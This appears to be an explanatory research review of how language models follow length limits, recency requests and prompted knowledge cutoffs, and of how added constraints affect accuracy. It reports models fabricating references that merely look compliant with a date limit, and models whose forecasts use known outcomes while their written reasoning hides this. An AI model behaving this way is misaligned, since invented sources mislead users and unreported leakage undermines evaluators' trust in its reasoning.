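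Asking for a range is safer. When Zhan and colleagues allowed 8 to 12 words, six models complied with a plain request 89.4% of the time and with an "avoid" version 80.6% of the time. A range usually works just as well for someone who needs a caption to fit a space.

Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, looked for phrasings that make GPT-5 and other models answer briefly. Their software made small changes to everyday questions, such as how to cook an omelette, and recorded whether the answer was shorter than 50 words. Gemini 2.5 Flash then turned the results into a list of strategies that work and ones that don't. On new questions, edits that followed the list got GPT-5 below 50 words in 86% of cases, compared with 33% for edits made without it.

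According to the list, GPT-5 responds well to a low word count that clearly applies to the response, such as "Set the maximum word count to X words" where X is 50 or less. It also responds to a limit on a named part of the output ("the length of the summary") and to "a single paragraph". The listed failures include "brief" or "concise" alone, limits of 100 or 200 words, minimums, and limits in characters or sentences.

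Some of these failures come from the test itself. It counted an answer as a success only if it had fewer than 50 words, so a 95-word answer to "at most 100 words" failed even though it obeyed the prompt. A four-sentence answer can easily exceed 50 words, and "concise" may have shortened an answer from 400 words to 80, which would also count as a failure. The failures on character limits are clearer evidence of disobedience. A limit of 100 characters leaves room for fewer than 20 words, so an answer of 50 words or more must have broken it. But this weakness may be specific to GPT-5, because the lists for GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommend character limits.

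### Default length and vague requests

The effect of "be brief" depends on how much a model writes without it. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (Borisov, Gröger and colleagues, 2026) measures this default length with YapBench, a set of 304 prompts that need only a very short answer. Sixty are unclear messages, such as "help" or a string of punctuation, where the model should just ask what the user wants. Another 126 are questions with a single short answer, and 118 ask for one line of code or a command.

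For each prompt, the researchers wrote the shortest answer that is still correct and clear. A model's YapScore is the number of characters by which its answer exceeds that length, or 0 if its answer is no longer. If the shortest answer is "Canberra", then "The capital of Australia is Canberra." has a YapScore of 29. The YapIndex is the average of the median scores in the three groups. A model with medians of 30, 60 and 300 would have an index of 130.

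Borisov and colleagues tested 76 models on YapBench and found that the wordiest had a median excess length about ten times that of the tersest. When messages were unclear, models tended to guess what the user wanted and write at length. When asked for one line of code, they added explanations and formatting. YapBench doesn't check whether answers are correct, so a short wrong answer gets a perfect score.

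The researchers link this tendency to training. Developers often train chat models on judgements of which of two answers is better, and the automated judges tend to rate the longer answer higher even when the quality is the same.

The same vague request can shorten one model's answers far more than another's. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) told models to answer multiple-choice questions with the letter and a one-sentence explanation. Such instructions cut the median length of large models' responses by 60%, from 197 tokens to 78, but shortened small models' responses by only 15%.

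### Adjusting when the model stops

An operator who wants shorter answers from every model can change the way the model ends its text. Alyosify, Imbabi and colleagues (2026), in *Say Less, Mean Better*, describe MinimalLM, a method that does this without further training. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, including a stop token that ends the answer. MinimalLM raises the stop token's score by

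*b* × *g* × 1.1 × ℓ × *m*.

Here *m* is the gap between the stop token's score and the highest token score. ℓ grows from 0 to 1 as the answer gets longer, and *g* depends on how uncertain the model is about the next token. *b* is 1 if the text has reached a natural end, such as a full stop or a closed bracket, and 0 otherwise. If the gap is 6 points and the other factors multiply to 0.5, the stop token gains 3 points and the model keeps writing. Once they multiply to more than 1, the stop token has the highest score and the answer ends. In practice, this takes effect after about 380 tokens.

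MinimalLM also adds a written instruction to give a complete answer in about 200 words. Alyosify and colleagues tested the parts separately on 330 questions with three small open models, and another language model graded the answers out of 10.

| Method | Fewer tokens | Answers cut off | Quality |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Unmodified models | 0% | 5.7% | 8.42 |
| Written instruction only | 45.3% | 0.6% | 8.07 |
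| Stop-token adjustment without checks for a natural end | 32.6% | 59.3% | 7.51 |
| MinimalLM | 47.6% | 0.0% | 8.04 |

When the researchers truncated the unmodified answers to save as many tokens as MinimalLM, quality fell to 6.46. Trimming back to the last full sentence raised it only to 6.82. Truncation removes whatever came later in the answer, whereas an answer planned for 200 words can cover every part of a question.

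The written instruction alone saved almost as many tokens as the whole system and scored slightly higher for quality. The adjustment helped most with Mistral-7B, which responded weakly to the instruction. It raised that model's savings from 17.5% to 23.1%, whereas Qwen2.5-3B had already saved 68.4% with the instruction alone. The adjustment needs access to the model's token scores, so someone typing into a chat service can't use it.

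The instruction made some answers longer. On mathematics questions, Mistral-7B normally used 183 tokens but used 260 with MinimalLM. The model seems to have treated 200 words as a length to reach, which is a drawback of using one word budget for every question.

### Whether brevity makes answers less accurate

Shorter answers leave out more detail. The grading model marked 22.9% of MinimalLM's answers as missing requested information, compared with 12.6% for the unmodified models, though people who checked a sample thought it reported too many omissions. Evidence is mixed on whether shortening answers also affects how often they contain false statements.

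*Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adding "Be concise" to the prompt shortened five small models' answers by only 11.5% on GSM8K, a set of simple math problems. Their accuracy stayed at 99.9% of its usual level.

The loss was slightly larger in *Ensuring Reproducibility in Generative AI Systems for General Use Cases* (2025), which added "Please write as concisely as possible" to the system prompt of models including GPT-4o mini and o4-mini. Conciseness scores rose from about 45 to 57 out of 100, while correctness fell for every model, by 1.2 to 2.1 percentage points (1.7 on average). Reasoning can decline much more, as it did when Twist and colleagues asked Qwen3-32B to be concise in programming tests.

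*Phare* (2025), a set of safety tests, found that most models gave more false information when the prompt asked for a concise answer. The researchers worried that the language models grading the answers might prefer longer ones, so they checked by hand 50 graded answers with the instruction and 50 without it. They found three grading mistakes in each group, which suggests that the graders weren't the cause. A likely reason is that correcting a false assumption takes more words than going along with it. For example, a short reply to someone who asks why an ineffective treatment works so well has little room to explain that it doesn't.

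Borisov and colleagues cite earlier work in which needlessly wordy answers were often less accurate than concise ones. The wordy answers also showed signs of uncertainty, so the models may have written more because they lacked the answer. In that case, a word limit would shorten a wrong answer without correcting it.

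## Requests for recent information or for an earlier cutoff date

A request about time is harder to check than a word limit, partly because "recent" can describe either the model or its sources. Only a router or a model menu can provide a recent model. For recent sources, the answering model has to pass the date on to a search tool, and the search engine needs a record of when each page was written. A user can also set an earlier date, as in "answer as if it were January 2020". The answering model then has to leave out information from after that date, and any search tool it uses has to leave out later pages.

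Requests for recent information and requests for an earlier cutoff date can call for opposite choices of model. A newly trained model's data covers more of the past year than an older model's, although the model can't cite this morning's news without a search tool. For an answer as of January 2020, the ideal model's training data would end then, so it would have no later information to leave out.

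### Recent sources

A date in the prompt affects a search only if the model puts it into the search request. *WebSwarm* (2026) describes a system of search agents whose search tool has an optional field for a date range. If the model leaves the field empty, the tool searches pages of any age. The field accepts only the past hour, day, week, month or year, so a model can't use it to ask for the last three years or for anything before April 2025. The model could write the years into the query or discard unsuitable pages after reading them, but the tool requires neither.

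Including a year in the query may have little effect. Many search systems turn the query and each document into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then return the documents whose numbers are closest to the query's. According to *TEMPS* (2026), the language models behind these systems never learned to distinguish between times, so a search can return a text on the right subject from the wrong year. Without a page's publication date, it is also hard to tell which year "earlier this year" refers to.

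Search engines may also apply a date limit badly. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) describes a forecasting system whose developers found the Brave search engine's date filter fairly reliable, but still had to check the pages for information from after the limit. They briefly tried five other services, including Perplexity and Tavily. Each had at least one serious drawback, such as an unreliable or missing date filter, a high price, or results that contained only snippets.

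There is little direct evidence on how often models with search respect a date range in the prompt. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested research agents from OpenAI and Google, and several ordinary models with search tools, on writing literature reviews. The researchers derived each of the 100 prompts from a published survey paper and included a date limit, such as "Ensure only papers published before April 2025 are referenced." Models ignored the limit and retrieved the survey itself, so the researchers added an instruction not to cite that paper, which protected the test but did not make the models respect the date.

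None of the scores in that test measures how many references were published after the cutoff. The closest is precision, the share of an agent's references that also appear in the original survey. A reference from after the cutoff lowers precision, but so does any older paper that the survey left out. OpenAI's agent had the highest precision, at 38.5%, but that figure does not show how many of its other references broke the date limit.

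A user who needs current information should probably still ask for it. *BlindToChange* (2026) reports that agents can find recent changes when a user asks about them, but often fail to look when the need is only implied.

### Recent references from memory

A model without a search tool can only write references from memory, and it can meet a date limit by putting a suitable year on a paper that doesn't exist. In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked four models for references to support 144 claims and looked up the resulting 17,443 references in two databases of publications. At most 47.5% of any model's references existed. The share fell most steeply when the prompt limited the publication years, alone or together with other constraints. The references stayed well formed, so a program that checked only their years and layout could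 have reported high compliance.

Vaguer wording has a similar effect. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), models fabricated 74.1% of references when asked for "recent and influential" work and 55.0% when asked for "seminal and foundational" work. All ten models did worse with the "recent" wording. This is likely because many training texts mention classic papers, while few mention papers from the last year before training ended. In *GhostCite* (2026), the share of invalid references rose with their stated year, from about 28% for 2000 to 99% for 2025. Newer models would probably shift that rise to later years without removing it.

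### Answering as of an earlier date

An instruction to answer as if nothing after a given date were known is called a prompted cutoff. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, tested such instructions on three kinds of question:

- 675 questions about facts that changed. With a cutoff in 2022, the US president should be Joe Biden, not Donald Trump.
- 303 questions about the meanings of words. With a cutoff around 2010, "TikTok" should mean the sound of a clock, not the video platform.
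- 689 questions about outcomes that depend on a later event. With a cutoff in 2018, the model should expect the Tokyo Olympics in 2020, because it shouldn't know about the pandemic that moved them to 2021.

In the prompt, the model was told that its memory ended on 31 December of a given year and that it should think silently and give only the answer. A second version allowed step-by-step thinking, also without showing it. On average, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B succeeded on 82.5% of questions about facts, 70.0% about meanings and 19.2% about dependent outcomes.

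For facts and dependent outcomes, success meant that the model changed its answer when it received the cutoff. For word meanings, Gao and colleagues used a program that scores how similar two texts are in meaning. Let *s*(old) be the similarity between the model's definition and the old meaning, and *s*(new) its similarity to the modern one. The model succeeded if the cutoff raised the value of

*s*(old) / (*s*(old) + *s*(new)).

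Suppose the model's definition has similarities of 0.30 to the old meaning and 0.90 to the modern one without a cutoff, which gives a score of 0.25, and 0.35 and 0.90 with a cutoff, which gives 0.28. This counts as a success, although the definition is still much closer to the modern meaning. The 70.0% is therefore the share of definitions that moved towards the old meaning, and fewer may have reached it.

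The expected answers about dependent outcomes are sometimes debatable too. One question asks for a prediction, as of 2021, of how NVIDIA's share price would change in 2023. The expected answer is "gradual growth", but a sensible investor could have predicted something else.

### Why a withheld fact can still shape a prediction

A cutoff date in the prompt doesn't change the model's parameters, so everything the model learned can still affect its answer. When a question is directly about a later fact, the model only has to recognise that the fact is too recent. For example, if the prompt sets a cutoff in 2020 and the user asks whether people in India can use TikTok, the model can recall that India's ban came after the cutoff and answer yes.

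Gao and colleagues deliberately left the disruptive event out of such questions, so the Olympics question doesn't mention the pandemic. The model was trained on many texts that place the Tokyo Olympics in 2021, and 2021 doesn't obviously break the rule, since any answer would be later than 2018. To answer correctly, the model has to infer that the Games were postponed to 2021, that the cause of the postponement came after the cutoff, and that people had previously expected them in 2020. A model that must answer immediately has little opportunity to do this. Gao and colleagues add that some training texts are undated, and that the training data may not have included instructions of this kind.

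Reasoning models, which can work through these steps before answering, did much better on dependent outcomes. The table gives success rates in percent, with a range where the two versions of the prompt produced different rates.

| Model | Facts | Word meanings | Dependent outcomes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 84.1–84.6 | 66.7 | 70.1–72.3 |
| o3 (reasoning) | 88.7–89.9 | 56.8–61.7 | 47.8–53.3 |
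| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.4–81.6 | 57.1–57.8 | 12.5–15.2 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5–86.5 | 69.3–74.6 | 14.4–20.1 |

Reasoning made much less difference to the other two kinds of question, and o3 did worse than GPT-4o on word meanings. Its result of about 50% on dependent outcomes is close to what random guessing would give. Gao and colleagues describe these questions as having two options, so a random choice would move away from the actual outcome about half the time. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did far worse than chance because they kept choosing what really happened.

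### Restating the cutoff before answering

Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, tried to improve the instruction by having the model write a sentence or two before its answer. In "self-recall", the model states when its knowledge ends, for example on 31 December 2004. In "question-recall", it gives a short overview of relevant facts from before the cutoff, with their years. A model can also do both in turn.

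Asai and colleagues tested these prompts on Gao and colleagues' questions and on a new set of 900 historical events, 100 from each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. The new questions ask whether a named event has ever occurred, with cutoffs set zero to nine years before it. Asai and colleagues kept only events whose year the model could state when given no cutoff, so its failures can't be explained by not knowing the dates. Llama 3.3 70B succeeded 72.0% of the time with the plain instruction and 89.5% when prompted to restate its cutoff and then recall facts. This combined prompt did best at all ten distances between cutoff and event.

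The correct answer was always "No" because the cutoff never came after the event, so any prompt that made the model answer "No" more often would have raised the score. The test therefore can't show whether the model also denied events from before the cutoff, which would be a serious fault in an answer about the past.

The dependent outcomes are a better test because the right answer varies. Asai and colleagues report two scores for these. The strict score counts only the answer that was correct at the cutoff, while the lenient score counts any answer except the actual outcome. The table shows strict scores in percent.

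| Added to the cutoff instruction | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 39.0 | 50.5 | 61.6 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 32.6 | 25.1 | 61.2 |
| Make a plan, then solve | 36.4 | 31.7 | 56.4 |
| Restate the cutoff | 53.2 | 64.6 | 68.4 |
| Recall dated facts | 43.6 | 55.1 | 68.9 |
| Restate, then recall | 58.6 | 66.4 | 70.2 |

Restating the cutoff in one short sentence helped all three models, but asking for step-by-step reasoning halved GPT-4o's score. In one example, a model with a cutoff in 2005 was asked when YouTube's Partner Program launched. With step-by-step reasoning, it recalled that the program began in 2007 and chose that year. After restating that its knowledge ended in 2004, it chose "never launched", the expected answer.

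A model given a cutoff date may still use later knowledge. Asked to define "flash mob" with a cutoff in 2003, a model wrote that its knowledge was limited to the time before 2003, then gave the modern definition. A final answer can also be correct when the reasoning before it breaks the cutoff. In another example, a model reasoned that El Salvador had passed a law on 9 June 2021 to make Bitcoin legal tender, then wrote that it had no information from after 2020 and answered "No", which counts as a success in the scoring.

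### When reasoning helps and when it hurts

Reasoning models did best in Gao and colleagues' study, but asking GPT-4o to reason made it do worse in the later one. These results are compatible if what a model reasons about matters more than whether it reasons. Asai and colleagues suspect that "Let's think step by step" directed GPT-4o's attention to the question, when the most relevant fact a model can recall is often the one it should ignore. Self-recall directs attention to the date instead.

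A model trained to reason may do both, recalling the later fact and then noticing that it came too late. The results for gpt-oss-120b, the only reasoning model in the later study, fit this explanation. It had the highest strict score with the plain instruction, and the step-by-step request hardly changed that score, probably because the model already reasons before it answers. Step-by-step reasoning also raised Llama's score on the 900 events from 72.0% to 82.2%. There, the model recalls the event's date, which it needs to compare with the cutoff. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

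The figures in the two studies can't be compared. With nearly the same instruction, GPT-4o scored 14.4% on dependent outcomes in the first study, and 50.5% strictly or 56.7% leniently in the second. On facts it scored higher in the first study, with 85.5% against 64.7%. Asai and colleagues had removed every question about facts or dependent outcomes that any of their models got wrong without a cutoff. They also describe the dependent questions as having four options, not two, so random guessing would earn 25% on the strict score and 75% on the lenient one. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's lenient score was 28.6%, which means it chose the actual outcome 71.4% of the time and wasn't guessing at random, even though its strict score of 25.1% was close to chance.

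### Why forecasting tests need more than an instruction

Researchers who measure how well models predict events would benefit from a reliable prompted cutoff. Waiting for events to happen can take months or years. A backtest avoids the wait by having the model forecast past events as if from an earlier date. The usual measure is the Brier score, the average of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the predicted probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always predicting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

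Even a slight influence from a known outcome can improve this score considerably. If an event didn't happen, a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 and one of 20% scores 0.04. A model could make that change without mentioning the outcome in its reasoning.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested nine models on 477 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. Of these, 201 were settled before any model's training ended, and the other 276 after every model's training had ended. Telling the models to use nothing from after the start of 2023 closed 48% of the gap between their scores on the two groups. It closed 91% of the gap on business questions but 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because elections and wars get so much coverage.

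Human forecasters scored about the same on both groups (0.232 and 0.243), which suggests that the older questions were not easier. Li and colleagues also compared two models on questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered that period, scored 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose data ended in September 2024, scored 0.204. The two were about equally good on later events, so the gap is strong evidence that the remaining advantage comes from knowing the outcomes.

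Reading the models' reasoning does not reliably reveal the leak. Reasoning models mentioned nothing from after the cutoff in 98.8% of their written reasoning, compared with 98.2% for other models, yet they kept a larger advantage on the older questions (0.097 against 0.067 in Brier score). Gao and colleagues found that reasoning models obeyed a cutoff better, but they counted changed answers, while this study measured how much knowing the outcome still improved a probability. A model can change its answer in clear cases and still make forecasts that are biased towards the known outcome.

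Some leaks were obvious. When asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100% because the Turkish and Hungarian parliaments had ratified the accession, which they did after the cutoff. Li and colleagues' example of a hidden leak is less convincing. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a 4% chance of a lasting ceasefire between Russia and Ukraine by January 2024, but a careful forecaster could have given the same estimate without knowing the outcome.

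Economic forecasts have the same problem. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes work by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which a model could often reproduce past economic figures almost exactly, even when told to respect a historical cutoff. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) cites Gao and colleagues' results as a reason to collect models' estimates before the official figures are published.

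Choosing events from after a model's training removes most of this knowledge, but a model that searches the web can still find the outcome. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the date filters of Google and DuckDuckGo on about 390 questions. Roughly a third of the pages returned contained information from after the date limit. At least one page revealed the answer for 41% of questions on Google and 55% on DuckDuckGo. One search returned a 2017 database of missile launches that its publisher had updated until 2023. Another returned a 2016 article with a recent headline among its related stories.

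El Lahib and colleagues then gave pages from Google to gpt-oss-120b. It scored 0.242 with pages free of later information, little better than always saying 50%. With pages that strongly hinted at the answer or stated it, the model scored 0.108, which would have made it look like an excellent forecaster. The average effect across all questions would be smaller, because the test used only questions for which at least one page revealed the answer.

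The choice of questions can leak the answer too. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine asking in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a 2025 test treats this question as settled, the answer must be no, because she would have turned 100 in 2026. They also warn that a developer's stated training cutoff is only a guide, and recommend leaving a gap of a few months after it.

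The recent benchmark FABench combines several safeguards. In *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, Wang, Wang and Deng (2026) asked eight models 287 questions as of 1 July 2026, after the end of every model's main training data. The models could search the live web and an archive of about 20 million news pages saved before that date. Another language model, which did not see the question or its answer, checked each web page for information from after 1 July and withheld 16.0% of more than 300,000 pages. When the researchers had it recheck 3,087 pages with more reasoning, it found later information in 14 that it had previously let through.

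Without search, the best model scored 55 on a scale where a constant forecast of 50% gets 50 and perfect forecasts get 100, so none of the models seemed to know the outcomes. With search, the leading models scored 57 to 58. The questions will lose their value once developers train models on data from after July 2026, so Wang and colleagues built software that can generate a new set for a later date. Another approach is to build the cutoff into the model. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) mentions DatedGPT, a method by Yan and Tang that accounts for dates during training to keep later information out.

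## Whether a constraint distracts a model from its task

A constraint might lower a model's accuracy even if it requires something the model would have done anyway. Qi and colleagues tested constraints of this kind on 21 models, and every model failed some tasks it had solved without them. But any change to a prompt can make a model fail some tasks it used to solve, so the constraints themselves probably lower accuracy less than the headline figures suggest.

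### How SustainScore works

The measure that Qi and colleagues use, SustainScore, takes four steps:

1. The model answers a set of tasks without constraints, and the researchers keep only the tasks it solves.
2. From each successful answer, they extract five constraints that the answer already meets, one each on length, keywords, method, style and structure.
3. They add the five constraints, in random order, to the original prompt.
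4. The same model answers the new prompt, and its SustainScore is the share of tasks it still solves.

Programs extracted the constraints on length and keywords, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, wrote the other three. When the researchers checked 200 constraints by hand, 195 matched the answers they came from. As a formula, the score is

SustainScore = (1 / |*S*|) Σ *J*(*M*(*x* ⊕ *C*)),

where *S* is the set of tasks the model solved at first, *x* ⊕ *C* is a task with its constraints added, and *M*(*x* ⊕ *C*) is the model's new answer. *J* is 1 if that answer solves the task and 0 if it doesn't, and Σ adds up the results for all the tasks in *S*. If a model solved 80 tasks at first and still solves 72 of them, its SustainScore is 90%. *J* takes no account of the constraints, so a model that ignored all of them would lose nothing.

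One of the tasks is a primary-school problem about crabs. Bo has 40, Monic has 4 fewer than Bo, and Rani has 10 more than Monic, which makes 122 in total. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved it without constraints. The added constraints were to avoid the word "metal", write at least 18 sentences, use clear headings and work out each person's number before adding them up. With these constraints, the model correctly found 40, 36 and 46 but gave their sum as 86. Its verification section checked the three numbers but not the sum.

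### The headline results

The tests covered 1,000 mathematics problems, 1,200 multi-hop questions (which require combining several facts) and just over 300 programming tasks. The table shows six models' SustainScores next to their scores on IFEval, the test of checkable written instructions, all as percentages.

| Model | IFEval | Mathematics | Multi-hop questions | Programming |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
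| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.5 | 96.7 | 85.0 | 92.6 |
| Qwen3-235B | 94.0 | 97.8 | 83.2 | 84.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 92.5 | 94.8 | 77.4 | 90.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.9 | 94.3 | 83.6 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 86.7 | 90.3 | 70.6 | 42.8 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 90.5 | 89.9 | 66.5 | 38.2 |

IFEval scores predict these losses poorly. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored less than two points above GPT-4.1 mini on that test but still solved 90% of the programming tasks it had solved without the added constraints.

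The programming figures need caution. Five of the leading models solved exactly 77.1% of the tasks before the researchers added constraints, so the test set or its grading may have capped their scores. GLM-Z1-32B solved 43.3%, or about 140 tasks, and its SustainScore of 38.2% means it solved about 50 of those with the constraints added. This model thinks before it answers, and the researchers limited every output to 8,192 tokens. If the constraints lengthened its thinking, it may have left some programs unfinished.

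### Losses that any new wording would cause

Suppose a model reliably solves 300 of 1,000 problems and has an even chance on 200 others. It solves about 400 on the first attempt, including 100 of the uncertain ones. On a second attempt, it solves about 350 of those 400, so its SustainScore would be 87.5% even if the constraints had no effect. The score also leaves out the uncertain problems that the model fails on the first attempt but solves on the second.

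Qi and colleagues ran the models at a temperature of 0, which removes deliberate randomness, so repeating a prompt exactly should usually produce the same answer. But adding constraints changes the prompt, and a small change can make a model fail a problem it had barely solved before.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) asked six open models for answers in a fixed format and compared these with the models' ordinary answers. About 24% of the ordinary answers that were correct became wrong in the fixed format. Overall accuracy fell much less, from 61.5% to 57.3%, because many other answers changed from wrong to right. The models would therefore keep about 76% of their ability on a measure like SustainScore, compared with 93% on overall accuracy.

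To check whether prompt length explained their results, Qi and colleagues reworded mathematics problems to match the length of the versions with constraints, without adding requirements. The table shows the percentage of previously solved problems that six models solved again.

| Model | Longer prompt, no constraints | Five constraints | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.7 | 86.5 | 6.2 |
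| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 87.2 | 5.4 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B | 95.7 | 91.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.2 | 90.3 | 2.9 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 97.9 | 89.9 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.5 | 91.3 | 4.2 |

The drop with the longer prompt is about half of the average loss, though the researchers call it negligible. That leaves roughly 3 to 8 percentage points attributable to the constraints. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which wasn't part of this check, lost 3.3% of its mathematics problems with constraints. Five of these six models lost more than that with the longer prompt alone, so its result is weak evidence that constraints interfere with mathematics.

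The effect of rewording is probably larger for multi-hop questions. Even Claude solved only 45.1% of them at first, so a greater share of its successes may have been due to luck. The researchers wrote instructions for lengthening these questions too, but reported the comparison only for mathematics.

### Constraint types and the missing control for code

The losses were largest in programming, which had no comparable control. The results for single constraints are a rough substitute. Each figure in the next table is the average SustainScore of the smaller models when the prompt contained just one constraint.

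| Task | Length | Keyword | Style | Method | Structure |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics | 87.5 | 89.0 | 89.6 | 90.4 | 90.3 |
| Multi-hop questions | 70.1 | 73.2 | 74.2 | 74.9 | 77.4 |
| Programming | 73.9 | 70.0 | 83.0 | 86.9 | 87.4 |

With a single constraint on structure, these models lost about 13% of their programming tasks. A neutral rewording would probably not cause a larger loss. With all five constraints, the same models lost about 36% on average, so at least 23 points of that loss probably come from the constraints. The effect on code therefore looks fairly large for these models, though smaller than the raw scores suggest.

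In mathematics, the smaller models averaged about 87% with five constraints, hardly less than with one. If each constraint distracted the model separately, the loss should have grown more. Qi and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they required between 1 and 16 keywords in answers to mathematics problems. Most of the loss came with the first five keywords, and further keywords added little. The models satisfied the keyword constraints over 94% of the time on average, while their SustainScore averaged 84%. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports that a mandatory word is among the easiest constraints to satisfy alongside many others, so compliance wouldn't be this high for every kind of constraint.

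### Correct solutions that fail the test

A model can reason correctly about a programming task and still fail it because of how it satisfies a constraint. Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked to write a function called "are_intervals_intersecting", which determines whether two ranges of numbers overlap. An added constraint required the word "close" in the function or variable names. The model renamed the function "are_close_intervals_intersecting". Its logic was correct, but a test that calls the function by its original name would fail. The model could have met both requirements by putting "close" in a variable name.

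Qi and colleagues call this an output specification error: the model finds the core solution but misses a requirement such as a name, a unit or a boundary case. They identified the category by reading 50 failures from all three kinds of task but counted such errors only in mathematics. There, models that answer directly made more reasoning errors, while models that reason before answering were more likely to give the right solution in the wrong form.

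There is no count for code, so it is unclear how many of the tasks that GPT-4.1 mini lost involved a renamed function. A keyword constraint hurt programming performance more than any other single constraint, which suggests that such conflicts were common. A renamed function breaks an automated system just as badly as a reasoning error does, but a programmer could fix it in seconds.

Telling the models to put the correct solution first and the constraints second made little difference. Across six models tested on mathematics, the change in SustainScore ranged from −1.2 to +2.8 points. Asking them to think step by step before writing an answer that met the constraints was riskier, as GLM-Z1-32B's score fell from 89.9% to 77.9%.

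### Attention and training

Qi and colleagues also looked for signs of distraction inside the models. When a language model predicts a token, it assigns attention weights to the earlier tokens, which determine how much information it takes from each. At every step, the researchers found the smallest set of tokens that together received half the attention. Their score is the constraints' share of this set divided by the constraints' share of the whole text. If constraints make up 20% of the text and 30% of the set, the score is 1.5. They averaged the scores over the last four layers.

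In seven models answering mathematics problems, failed answers had higher scores for attention to the constraints than successful ones at most steps, and the gap widened towards the end. The researchers suggest that excessive attention to the constraints could explain the failures, but the evidence is only a correlation. A constraint that is awkward to satisfy might both attract attention and cause errors, or the model might return to the constraints after it has already gone wrong. A better test would reduce attention to the constraints during an answer and see whether the model solved more problems.

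The evidence about training is mixed too. In mathematics, models trained with reinforcement learning had SustainScores 1 to 6 points higher than related models trained on direct answers. But some of them were poor at following instructions. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B had a higher SustainScore than Qwen2.5-32B (95.8% versus 92.8%) but a much lower IFEval score (52.8% versus 87.4%), so it may have kept its accuracy partly by ignoring the constraints.

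The researchers also conclude that training on long chains of reasoning makes models more vulnerable to constraints. In mathematics, this training lowered the Llama model's score from 87.2% to 75.2%, though the larger Qwen models lost less than 2 points. The programming results contradict that conclusion. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on long reasoning kept 92.1% of its programming tasks, compared with 55.9% for the ordinary version, and the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions had similar gaps. Reasoning before answering may help a model detect conflicts between a constraint and the task.

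### Added requirements in science

Shen and colleagues made a more direct comparison that didn't select tasks by earlier success. They gave GPT-5.2 and Qwen3.5-397B scientific questions with and without added requirements. Both models were generally more accurate on the original questions in most of the five sciences tested. A grading model judged only whether the answer was scientifically right, so a correct answer in the wrong format still counted. The drop in accuracy therefore reflects more than format errors. But the test didn't control for prompt length, so it can't separate the effect of the requirements from that of the extra text.

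Requirements can also interfere with the content of an answer. One physics problem described a circuit with an external resistance *R* and a battery with an internal resistance *r*, with an added requirement to write everything in lowercase. The model got the physics right but broke the rule by using capitals for *R* and several other quantities. In the final line, it gave the range for the external resistance using lowercase *r*, the problem's symbol for the internal resistance.

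In the six models Shen and colleagues examined, answers that met every constraint tended to be correct slightly more often. The correlation between correctness and full compliance ranged from 0.01 for Grok 4 Fast to 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. If following constraints regularly distracted models from the science, compliant answers should be wrong more often. The correlations don't rule out interference, because easy questions could raise both correctness and compliance and hide a modest trade-off.

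### Text that has nothing to do with the task

A constraint could change a model's accuracy by adding words, whatever they mean. Kassner and Schütze's experiment with "Talk?" showed that one misleading word could change BERT's answer. But irrelevant text doesn't always lower accuracy. *Spurious Prompts* (Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues, 2026) cites 2022 work by Webson and Pavlick in which models performed well with irrelevant or misleading prompts. Batorski and colleagues then searched for unrelated instructions that would improve a model's answers.

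Their software had Qwen3.5-27B write 24 instructions based on elements such as a persona, a ritual or a tone of voice. A filter rejected any instruction containing words connected to the task, such as "number" or "calculate" for mathematics. The software tested the rest, had the model write variations on the best five, and repeated this for three rounds. It chose the winning instruction using one set of questions and tested that instruction on another set.

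Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% accuracy on seven benchmarks with the winning unrelated instructions, compared with 59.8% with a standard prompt for step-by-step reasoning and 68.0% with prompts from PromptWizard, a program that writes prompts for a particular task. The smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, did slightly worse with the unrelated instructions than with step-by-step reasoning (42.7% against 43.8%).

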